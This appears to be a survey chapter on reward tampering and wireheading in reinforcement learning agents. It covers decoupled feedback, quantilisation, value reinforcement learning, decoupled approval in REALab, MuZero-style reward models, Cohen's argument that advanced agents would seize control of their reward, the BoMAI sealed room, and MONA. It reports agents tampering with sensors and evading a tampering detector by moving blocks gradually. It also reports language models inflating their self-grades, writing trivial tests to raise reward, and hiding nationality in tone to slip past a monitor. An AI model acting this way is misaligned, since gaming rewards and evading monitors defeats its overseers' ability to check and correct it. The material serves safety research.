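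In a simple example, two states each have a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent instead receives reports about both states in each state, and all the reports agree that the first reward is 0 and the second is 1, then it knows these are the true rewards, because they could only be different if both states were corrupt.

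Theorem 19 generalises this example. The agent can learn the true reward function in a finite expected time if, for every state, it can get a report of that state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With two corrupt states ($q = 2$), reports from five different states are enough, because at least three of them are correct and so the majority value is the true one.

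The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward approaches zero under the same conditions (Theorem 20). The proof compares this agent with a policy that explores until it knows the reward function and then runs a standard learning algorithm. That policy's average regret approaches zero in every possible world. The Bayesian agent minimises expected regret, so its average regret must also approach zero in every world to which it assigns a positive probability.

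The guarantee in Theorem 19 may take a long time to arrive. The proof uses an agent that wanders at random, and bounds its learning time by

$$4D\,|A|^{2D}\,|S|^3,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $|S|$ the number of states and $D$ the longest expected journey between two states by the best route. For 10 states, 4 actions and journeys of up to 5 steps, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored deliberately should need far fewer.

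Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues think that stories could supply suitable data, since an agent in almost any situation can hear a story about almost any other. Careful evaluations by a supervisor in the lab could also work. They are less confident about agents that infer people's aims by watching their actions, because an action mostly gives information about the situations that can follow it.

In their two-state example, a robot always sees a person in the second state choose the action that favours staying there, but half the time the person leaves anyway. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often succeed, with the robot misreading the action. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the robot has no evidence from the first state. A robot that considers misreading less likely will stay in the second state forever, and may get the worst possible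 result.

The theorems on cross-checking also assume that errors are local, meaning that a report is wrong because of where the agent hears it, not because of what it is about. A supervisor who is mistaken about showers will make the same mistake in every room, so a majority vote will confirm it. The model also assumes that the agent can see its true state and that the corruption function never changes. An agent that can build a delusion box may violate both assumptions.

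### Choosing at random among good options

An agent without decoupled data can still reduce its worst-case regret by trying less hard to maximise its observed reward. In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent picks at random from the best options instead of taking the best one. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

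In an easy environment, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ states have a reward as high as $\delta$. At most $q$ of the states on the list are corrupt, and in the worst case these have a true reward of 0. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{(1-\delta)|S|}\right).$$

Raising $\delta$ improves the honest states on the list but shortens the list, so a corrupt state becomes more likely to be picked. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$. Theorem 23 then limits the long-run regret to

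$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

per step. With one corrupt state in a thousand, $\delta$ is about 0.97 and the list contains at least 32 states. The regret is at most about 0.06, while the agents of Theorem 16 may lose nearly everything.

Whether an agent randomises over actions or over states affects how often it ends up in a corrupt state. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state worth 0.9, and 99 other actions lead to a corrupt state that appears to be worth 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks one of the two states at random, so it has an even chance of reaching the uncorrupted one.

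Most agents can't collect reward by staying in one place. For such agents, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues define a quantiliser that chooses among policies drawing their rewards from separate sets of states. They offer it for theoretical purposes only, because it has to estimate the value of every policy. Its guarantee is also weak if the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewards. They speculate that a quantiliser in the CoastRunners boat race might have to give up only about 20 per cent of its score to choose from a large range of winning policies.

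They tested the simple version on a small grid. Each goal tile has a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0, and empty tiles have a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
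| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, $\delta = 0.8$ | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning got stuck on the corrupt tile regardless of the number of goal tiles. The quantilisers did much better on average, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the wrong tile stays there. The formula gives $\delta = 0.8$ for this grid, which was the worst choice with one goal tile. The grid is not an easy environment in the theorem's sense, because most of its tiles have low rewards. Even so, choosing the goal and the corrupt tile equally often would have earned about 0.45, so something in the implementation must have favoured the corrupt tile.

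*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the premise that optimising a faulty score harder can make the result worse. It studies methods that use an imperfect reward to select among a language model's outputs. As the selection gets stronger, the true reward may rise at first and then fall. The paper proposes hedging, which balances a high score against staying close to what the model would have produced anyway.

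*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found such a decline in a system that plans by simulation. A robot policy proposes $N$ short sequences of actions, and a verifier predicts where each would lead and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers rescored the selected sequence in an accurate simulator. In one comparison, as $N$ increased from 5 to 50, the verifier's score kept rising while the accurate score fell. Searching through more candidates gave the robot more chances to find one that the verifier overrated, even though the robot had not tampered with the verifier.

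### Reward as evidence about utility

An agent that treats reward as evidence may still have an incentive to corrupt it, if false evidence would make its goal easier to achieve. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a restriction on the agent's actions that removes this incentive. The agent takes one action $a$, reaches a state $s$ and receives one reward $r$. A person tries to send the agent the true utility $u(s)$ of the state, but the action may also have altered the reward sensor.

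The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, predicts what will happen, including the effects of an altered sensor. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability of reaching a state and $B(r\mid s)$ the probability of receiving a certain reward there. The other, $C$, gives a weight $C(u)$ to each utility function that might be the true one. These weights also imply a prediction of the reward,

$$C(r\mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u),$$

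which is what the agent would expect from an intact sensor. The value of an action is the expected utility of its result, judged by what the agent will believe after it has received the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Without any restriction, this agent is equivalent to one that optimises the reward signal. Once it receives $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that gives $s$ a different value. It therefore believes that the state is worth exactly $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected reward.

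Suppose the agent is playing chess and considers two utility functions, both of which give 0 to an undecided game. The first has a weight of 2/3 and gives −1 to losing, while the second has a weight of 1/3 and gives 1 to losing. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, it will conclude that the second function is correct and that losing was worth 1. The agent therefore chooses to lose, because keeping the game undecided is worth only 0.

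#### How the constraint works

Everitt and Hutter allow the agent only consistency-preserving actions. For every state that the action might lead to, and every reward, the two predictions must agree:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

Losing with the sensor fixed at 1 fails this test because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$.

To see why this removes the incentive, take the average of the agent's future beliefs about $u$, weighted by the probability of each reward. For a permitted action, $C(r\mid s)$ can replace $B(r\mid s)$, and by Bayes' rule

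$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The agent therefore can't expect any permitted action to move its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Putting this result into the formula for $V(a)$ gives Theorem 14:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by forging it. In the chess example, losing honestly is now worth $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, and the agent prefers to keep the game undecided.

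The agent can still learn, because the constraint fixes only the average of its future beliefs. Unlike a corruption-aware planner whose reward predictor ignores future feedback, the agent also has no reason to prevent itself from learning, because it judges each result by its later beliefs.

The test permits some tampering. If the agent is certain that an undecided game is worth 0, it is allowed to fix its sensor at 0, although it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and Hutter also say the agent may take an action that loses the game and makes the sensor swap 1 and −1. But their definition forbids this action, because the swap would make the probability of a reward of 1 equal to 2/3, twice what $C$ predicts.

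#### What it assumes

The designers need a set of weights $C$ that agrees with $B$ whenever the sensor is intact, but they don't have to list the ways of tampering or find the sensor in the agent's model of the world. Everitt and Hutter suggest working the weights out from a few states in which the sensor is certain to be intact. In a toy model with 10 utility functions and 7 possible rewards, two well-chosen states were enough. A reward-signal optimiser in this model always chose a sensor setting that reported the maximum reward, while under most settings of the model the constrained agent could choose only states with an intact sensor.

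It is an open question how well the method works if $B$ and $C$ agree only approximately. The constraint also forbids any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an inconsistent state, which might leave a real agent with no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the predictions could instead agree on average over states, and leave open how to extend the result to an agent that takes more than one action.

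Value reinforcement learning also assumes that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately alters it. If the shower unexpectedly shorted the house robot's sensor, the robot would treat the false reward as evidence of what people want. The method removes a reason for the agent to corrupt the reward, but it does not identify corruption that is already there.

### Decoupled approval

Both approaches so far need beliefs or data that are hard to supply to a neural network. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) adapted decoupling to ordinary model-free algorithms. At each step, the agent asks a supervisor how good a particular action would be in the current state. The answer, called approval, already takes the action's later consequences into account, so the agent learns to take the action with the highest approval and does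 not plan ahead.

A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other. Suppose the supervisor gives 1 to working and 0 to tampering, and that tampering adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives at that step. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. A decoupled agent that tampers half the time receives an average of 1 + 5 = 6 when it asks about working and 0 + 5 = 5 when it asks about tampering, so it learns to work even though its feedback is corrupt half the time.

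Proposition 7 states this for policy gradients, a method that adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the feedback. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the approval of action $k$, and $c$ the amount that corruption adds. Because the agent chose $k$ independently of the action it took, the expected adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

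The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. Corruption therefore has no effect on the expected adjustment.

Independent sampling is not enough with Q-learning, because while the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more. Over training, questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to answers about actions the agent seldom asks about. In the example with a bonus of 10, the corrected algorithm favoured working for over 80 per cent of the time in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected version did so in 15 runs, and Q-learning without decoupling did so in none.

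#### The REALab experiments

To test the method with neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks represents the feedback value, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to gather the small apples first.

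The supervisor was a network trained on the same task with rewards that the agent could not tamper with. It did not try to detect or punish tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback differed from its correct value by more than 10 at any point.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
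| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Replacing reward with approval reduced tampering the most. An agent that doesn't plan ahead has no reason to look for the blocks, and the approval agents tampered only when they came across blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, it brought tampering down to the level of the agent trained with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

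The penalty failed even though the detector fired in 98 per cent of episodes with a previously unseen standard agent. The agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results average only two training runs per agent, and the supervisor was more reliable than a person would be. A person would also find it harder to judge an action that the agent never carries out. The proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount whatever the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action might specifically raise approval of itself. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good.

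#### Later tests

*MONA* (2025) also combines approval with agents that do not plan ahead, and examines how much the supervisor should know about an action's results. A supervisor who predicts the results without seeing them can't reward a trick merely because it worked. But if the supervisor bases approval on the final reward, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, with the same incentives.

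*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaced the supervisor with a learned classifier in a 4 by 4 grid and found no reward hacking. This is weak evidence, because the classifiers may have been too poor for the agent to learn anything from them, including reward hacking. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tests a simpler kind of decoupling, in which a model still grades its own work but the grade no longer affects its reward. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks, the models inflated their grades when the grades determined the reward, without becoming correspondingly more accurate. This was especially so on ambiguous tasks such as summarisation. Decoupling reduced the inflation, though the models could remain overconfident. A model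 that understood its situation might still inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether its developers deploy it.

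## Planners that learn to predict their reward

Many practical planners have no reward function to run on simulated futures, so they learn from experience to predict the reward signal, then choose a plan with a high predicted total. DeepMind's AlphaGo has the rules of Go in its code, so it can simulate a game to the end and check who has won. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, has no rules to plan with and must learn what its moves lead to, including how much reward they bring.

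### Where the reward model enters

MuZero chooses an action in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses recent observations into a hidden state, $z_0$.
2. Another network takes the hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward signal that comes with it. Repeating this step simulates a longer plan.
3. At the end of the plan, a value function estimates the total reward still to come.
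4. The search adds up these predictions for many plans and takes the first action of a promising one.

A plan of $n$ steps therefore scores

$$\hat u_t = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^k\,\hat r_t(z_k) + \gamma^n\,\hat v_t(z_n),$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the reward model and $\hat v_t$ the value function, both as they stand when the agent chooses. Training later adjusts both to fit the signals that the agent received. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post, describes a general version of this design, in which the agent's predictive model also covers the agent itself.

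The formula resembles both of Everitt and Hutter's utility functions. As in $u^{\mathrm{SO}}_t$, a function that is already in place scores every simulated step. But training fits that function to the signals $r_k$, which are the terms of $u^{\mathrm{RL}}$. If $\hat r_t$ correctly predicts forged signals, the planner is a reward-signal optimiser. If $\hat r_t$ has only learned to recognise good work, forged signals add nothing to a plan's score and the planner acts like a simulation optimiser. The planner's behaviour therefore depends on what $\hat r_t$ predicts for futures that contain corruption, about which the agent may have no data.

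### Freezing or retraining the reward model

Suppose the reward model in the three-step example was trained only on working, which earned 0.6 per step, and idling, which earned 0.1. It must then predict the signals the agent would receive after rewriting the reward function.

| What the reward model has learned to track | Working | Rewriting | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the work | 1.8 | 0.3 | Working |
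| The memory cell that holds the reward | 1.8 | 3.0 | Rewriting |

Both versions fit the training data perfectly. The version that tracks the memory cell also needs a world model good enough to predict what the cell will contain.

Suppose the agent tracks the work but rewrites its reward function by accident while exploring. If its designers froze the reward model before the accident, the model still predicts 0.3 for rewriting, and the agent goes back to working. If training continues, the model learns from the new signals of 1. Suppose each signal moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1. After eight signals, the prediction has risen from 0.1 to 0.61 per step, and rewriting scores higher than working. Because the rewritten function keeps sending these signals, one accident may be enough to make the agent choose rewriting from then on.

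Freezing also has drawbacks, because a frozen model can't learn from the designers' corrections and keeps any errors from its training. A planner that searches widely will tend to find futures that the model overrates, as the robot planner did with its verifier.

MuZero's search scores the whole plan with the current reward predictor $\hat r_t$ and doesn't simulate the model's retraining. Like a corruption-unaware planner, it therefore has no incentive to encourage or prevent later changes to the model. A corruption-aware planner might try to stop the retraining.

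### Testing where reward comes from

A more capable agent might corrupt its reward without first doing so by accident. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that such an agent would do this deliberately, first as an experiment and then to gain control of the signal. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter summarise it in an article for The Decoder.

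One thought experiment uses a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, which removes the problem of misspecification. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the picture and sends it to the agent as its reward.

The agent has to work out what determines this reward. It could equal the number on the box (Cohen's distal model) or the number the camera records (the proximal model). As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward. The no-free-lunch results rest on a similar ambiguity, but here the agent can run an experiment to tell the two models apart.

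The agent can hold a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward physically depends on what the camera records. This result refutes the box hypothesis, and the agent then has an incentive to control the camera's view for as long as it can.

A simple calculation shows when the test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work keeps the box at 0.6. For the test, the agent stops work for one step, which lowers the box to 0.1, and shows the camera a 1. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis and $n$ the number of steps it cares about, without discounting. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can keep the paper in place and gain 0.4 at every step. If the box hypothesis is true, it loses 0.5 once and goes back to work. Testing is better when

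$$0.4\,p\,n > 0.5\,(1-p).$$

| Probability of the camera hypothesis | Shortest horizon at which the agent tests |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 steps |
| 1 in 10 | 12 steps |
| 1 in 100 | 124 steps |
| 1 in a million | About 1.25 million steps |

By contrast, if a planner ignored what it could learn from the test and had to choose between working throughout and holding up the paper throughout, it would choose the paper only if $p$ were above 5/9, however long its horizon. MuZero's search does not explicitly compare hypotheses about reward in this way, although it might still try the paper while exploring.

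#### The six assumptions

Cohen lists six assumptions, each of which may fail for some agents.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that an agent can do without working out its goal as it goes |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents with a special design that prevents this |
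| 3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly biased towards the box hypothesis | Chess programs |
| 4. Experiments cost it little | Agents with short horizons |
| 5. Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents in a sealed room |
| 6. It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | Agents not much more capable than people |

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the experiment. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates assumption 2, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

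Assumptions 5 and 6 imply that the agent's tampering would endanger people. An agent that only put a piece of paper in front of its camera, or overwrote the memory cell that holds its reward, would soon lose its reward because people would notice and switch it off. An agent with a long horizon would therefore do better to make sure that nobody could interfere. In The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that it would never finish securing its reward, since it could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or people. It would compete for that energy with people, who need some of it to grow food.

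The interviewer suggested that other advanced agents might keep such an agent in check. Cohen replies that these agents would also take control of their own rewards if they could. The more capable agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen expects an agent that can't gain lasting control to avoid anything that looks bad, since it would lose future reward if it were switched off. Good behaviour in weaker agents is therefore compatible with the argument, so the last two assumptions are hard to test by watching those agents.

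### How strongly the agent favours one explanation

Assumption 3 is the most vulnerable because it depends on how a particular system generalises from its training. Cohen accepts that the assumption would probably fail for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler explanation than one about a planet with a computer that runs a chess game and sends out rewards. The program would also have trouble devising an experiment, because it can only move pieces.

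Some agents, such as AIXI, give longer hypotheses less weight. If the camera hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, it starts with about a millionth of the box hypothesis's weight. The agent in the example above would then test the camera only if its horizon were at least about 1.3 million steps. Each additional bit doubles the required horizon.

Cohen thinks the gap would be small for an agent that does a wide range of useful work. Such an agent already needs to understand computers and cameras, so the hypothesis that its reward comes through a camera adds little to its model. This is plausible, but the argument includes no measurement of the gap for a neural network, whose biases depend on its design and training data. A network might favour either hypothesis for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis's length.

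Designers could try to create a stronger bias, for example by covering the camera during training and telling the agent to ignore the resulting rewards. But telling it requires another signal, such as one from a button. A slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis then still fits the evidence: the reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Cohen says that repeated complications like this might eventually make the camera hypothesis too unlikely for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate this.

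Making the signal harder to reach is a different remedy. It gives the agent no more reason to favour the box hypothesis, and Cohen already assumes that gaining lasting control is very hard.

### Supplying the reward function

A simulation optimiser doesn't have to infer what produces its rewards, because it already has its reward function as code. But if that code takes the camera's picture as its input in the magic box example, the agent would still have an incentive to hold up the paper, as with the picture taped over the camera in the three-step example. It wouldn't need to run an experiment first. To remove this incentive, the designers would have to supply a function that scores the agent's beliefs about the box.

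Cohen doubts that designers know how to supply such a function for a broad goal. They can type "make the world better" into a computer, but they also need a program that uses those words to select actions as intended. He has seen no convincing proposal, though he doesn't consider the problem impossible.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alex Turner's forum post *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges the idea that a trained agent would want reward. In the interview with Hear This Idea, the host explains this view by comparing two ways to produce a well-behaved dog. A trainer can give a dog treats until it performs tricks to get more. A breeder can pick the best-behaved of ten dogs and breed from it, and none of the dogs need to know that anyone is selecting them. On Turner's view, reward in training may work more like the breeder's choice.

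Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to learn in its first few attempts what each game rewards, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. If it can also interfere with that observation, the argument applies, whatever the agent's aim is called. He adds that a system is unlikely to become far better than people at maximising reward without in some sense trying to.

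The reply works best for agents that have to discover their goals while they run. A system that does one familiar task with a fixed policy needs no evidence about its goals. Cohen agrees that a chess program may simply aim to win. In his terms, the program is certain that reward comes from winning, so assumption 3 fails in a helpful way.

Evolution selected people for having descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim. This may be weaker evidence for Turner than it seems because, as Cohen points out, evolution selects only on what has actually happened. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a learned world model can train the policy on imaginary experience. It could therefore reward a policy for exploiting a corrupted signal before the agent had ever encountered one, if the model predicted the signal correctly.

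Experiments with language models provide evidence on part of this dispute. The grade inflation in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* suggests that training on a corruptible reward can produce corruption. It doesn't establish whether the models aimed at reward or had only learned a habit that reward reinforced. The models also didn't plan by simulating futures with a learned reward model.

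### Known rewards and learned values

Even a planner with a known reward function may not pursue it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, explains that planners like MuZero usually evaluate long-term plans with a learned value function. Training makes this function approximate the true total of future rewards, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations, which an inventive planner is especially likely to consider.

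If the designers replace $\hat r_t$ in the formula for $\hat u_t$ with the exact reward function but leave $\hat v_t$ as it is, most of a plan's score can still come from $\hat v_t$. When the search looks five steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.99$ and every step of an endless task earns the same reward, $\hat v_t$ accounts for about 95 per cent of the score, and the exact reward function directly determines only the other 5 per cent.

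Byrnes illustrates the difference with addictive drugs. Taking such a drug would produce a strong reward in the brain, but many people avoid it because they don't want to become addicted. Their learned values oppose something their reward function favours. Some people go further and change the reward itself. An alcoholic, for example, may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant.

An artificial agent could reject a plan to forge its reward signals because its value function gave that plan a low score. This would protect it from wireheading, but the agent might also edit its reward function to match values its designers never intended. Normally, an agent that carries out a bad plan receives a low reward, and training corrects the value function. Byrnes warns that the correction may come too late if the plan was to edit the reward function or copy the agent to another computer.

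Accurate values would not solve the problem by themselves either. Byrnes is responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, who propose reward functions that combine measurements from the world and adapt to users' feedback. If a user asks to become fitter, the reward function might combine heart rate, sleep and step count. An agent with accurate values could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to give positive feedback. Byrnes argues that using feedback to choose among reward functions doesn't help if they all have dangerous optima.

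### Limiting how far ahead the agent cares

A short horizon can remove the incentive to corrupt without changing what the agent believes about its reward. An agent that cares about only the next five steps runs the test with the paper only if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above 20 per cent. If it cares about a single step, the threshold is about 56 per cent. Such an agent would also gain less from lasting control of the reward, because most of the benefit would come after its horizon.

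Cohen warns that the length of the horizon must also be secure. Suppose an agent maximises its reward until a timer goes off in an hour. It may be unable to take over the world in that time, but it could have a reason to break the timer so that the hour never ends. Designers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the timer.

#### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, combines a short horizon with physical isolation in an agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). A human operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, reads the text it produces and gives it rewards. The agent maximizes only the rewards within the current episode, which ends before the operator leaves.

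In older proposals for boxing an AI, the operator usually sits outside the box, so the agent can try to influence the world through that person. BoMAI's operator can't act on the outside world until the episode is over, and nothing the operator does afterwards adds to the agent's reward for that episode. Sensors can also end the episode early if they detect a possible information leak.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter claim that, in the limit, BoMAI is indifferent to gaining power in the outside world. They know of no earlier reinforcement learning algorithm with this property. The algorithm is too demanding to run, but they hope its design will carry over to practical ones. The agent can learn from all its past episodes, because how far ahead it seeks reward doesn't limit how much experience it learns from.

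The room doesn't remove the incentive to corrupt the reward within an episode. Cohen accepts that the agent might manipulate the operator into rewarding false answers. He considers this a much smaller problem, since designers could adjust the system between episodes without risking a catastrophe. The room also limits what the agent can do, because the agent can benefit the outside world only through what the operator learns and understands.

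### Planning through approval

*MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, tries to keep some of the benefits of long-term planning without giving the agent a long horizon. An overseer judges how useful each action will be later on, and the agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus this approval:

$$r^{\mathrm{MONA}}_i = r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit the action with later rewards, including any that the action helped to corrupt.

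Theorem 3.1 uses a causal influence diagram to compare the incentives of ordinary and MONA agents. When an ordinary agent chooses action $a_i$, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, reward and approval, because no path in the diagram leads from later rewards to its objective. It may still have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action.

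#### The camera and the boxes

The sensor-tampering experiment, called Camera Dropbox, adapts a toy problem that Stuart Armstrong described in 2015. An agent moves around a grid with two boxes and a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one box.

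The agent can instead push a box into the camera's line of sight. The episode then continues after the first delivery, so the agent can push the second box into the hole too, for another reward of 1. Blocking the camera therefore increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the best policies with value iteration, which computes each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. They based the approval on how well a policy with the intended behaviour would do from each state. Suppose that policy needs six more steps to deliver a box. A step towards the hole leaves five steps and a value of 0.95, while a step in the wrong direction leaves seven and a value of 0.93. This comparison doesn't include the extra reward from blocking the camera.

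The MONA agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. With longer horizons, the agent blocked the camera. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance and too short for the agent to discover that it could block the camera.

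For these intermediate horizons, the agent adds the approval to the rewards of the next few steps, much as MuZero adds a value to its predicted rewards. MuZero learns that value from real outcomes, so a successful trick can raise it, whereas MONA's approval is only a forecast.

The main Camera Dropbox experiment gives the agent a complete model of a very small world. It isolates the effect of the horizon and doesn't test what a learned reward model would predict about a blocked camera.

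#### Two language-model experiments

The other experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The first reward measured whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. MONA produced better programs but a lower measured reward. The researchers ran each method ten times.

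In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made the loan decision from the rewritten text. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but had little effect on the MONA agent's.

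The tampering returned when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish each application and used the result as approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision.

MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the tests and returns their expected answers. Designers can make the steps small enough for an overseer to check, but smaller steps leave more of the planning to the overseer.

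MONA can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they thought people could still detect and correct. Byrnes considers the approach too limiting and thinks artificial general intelligence will probably need long-term goals.
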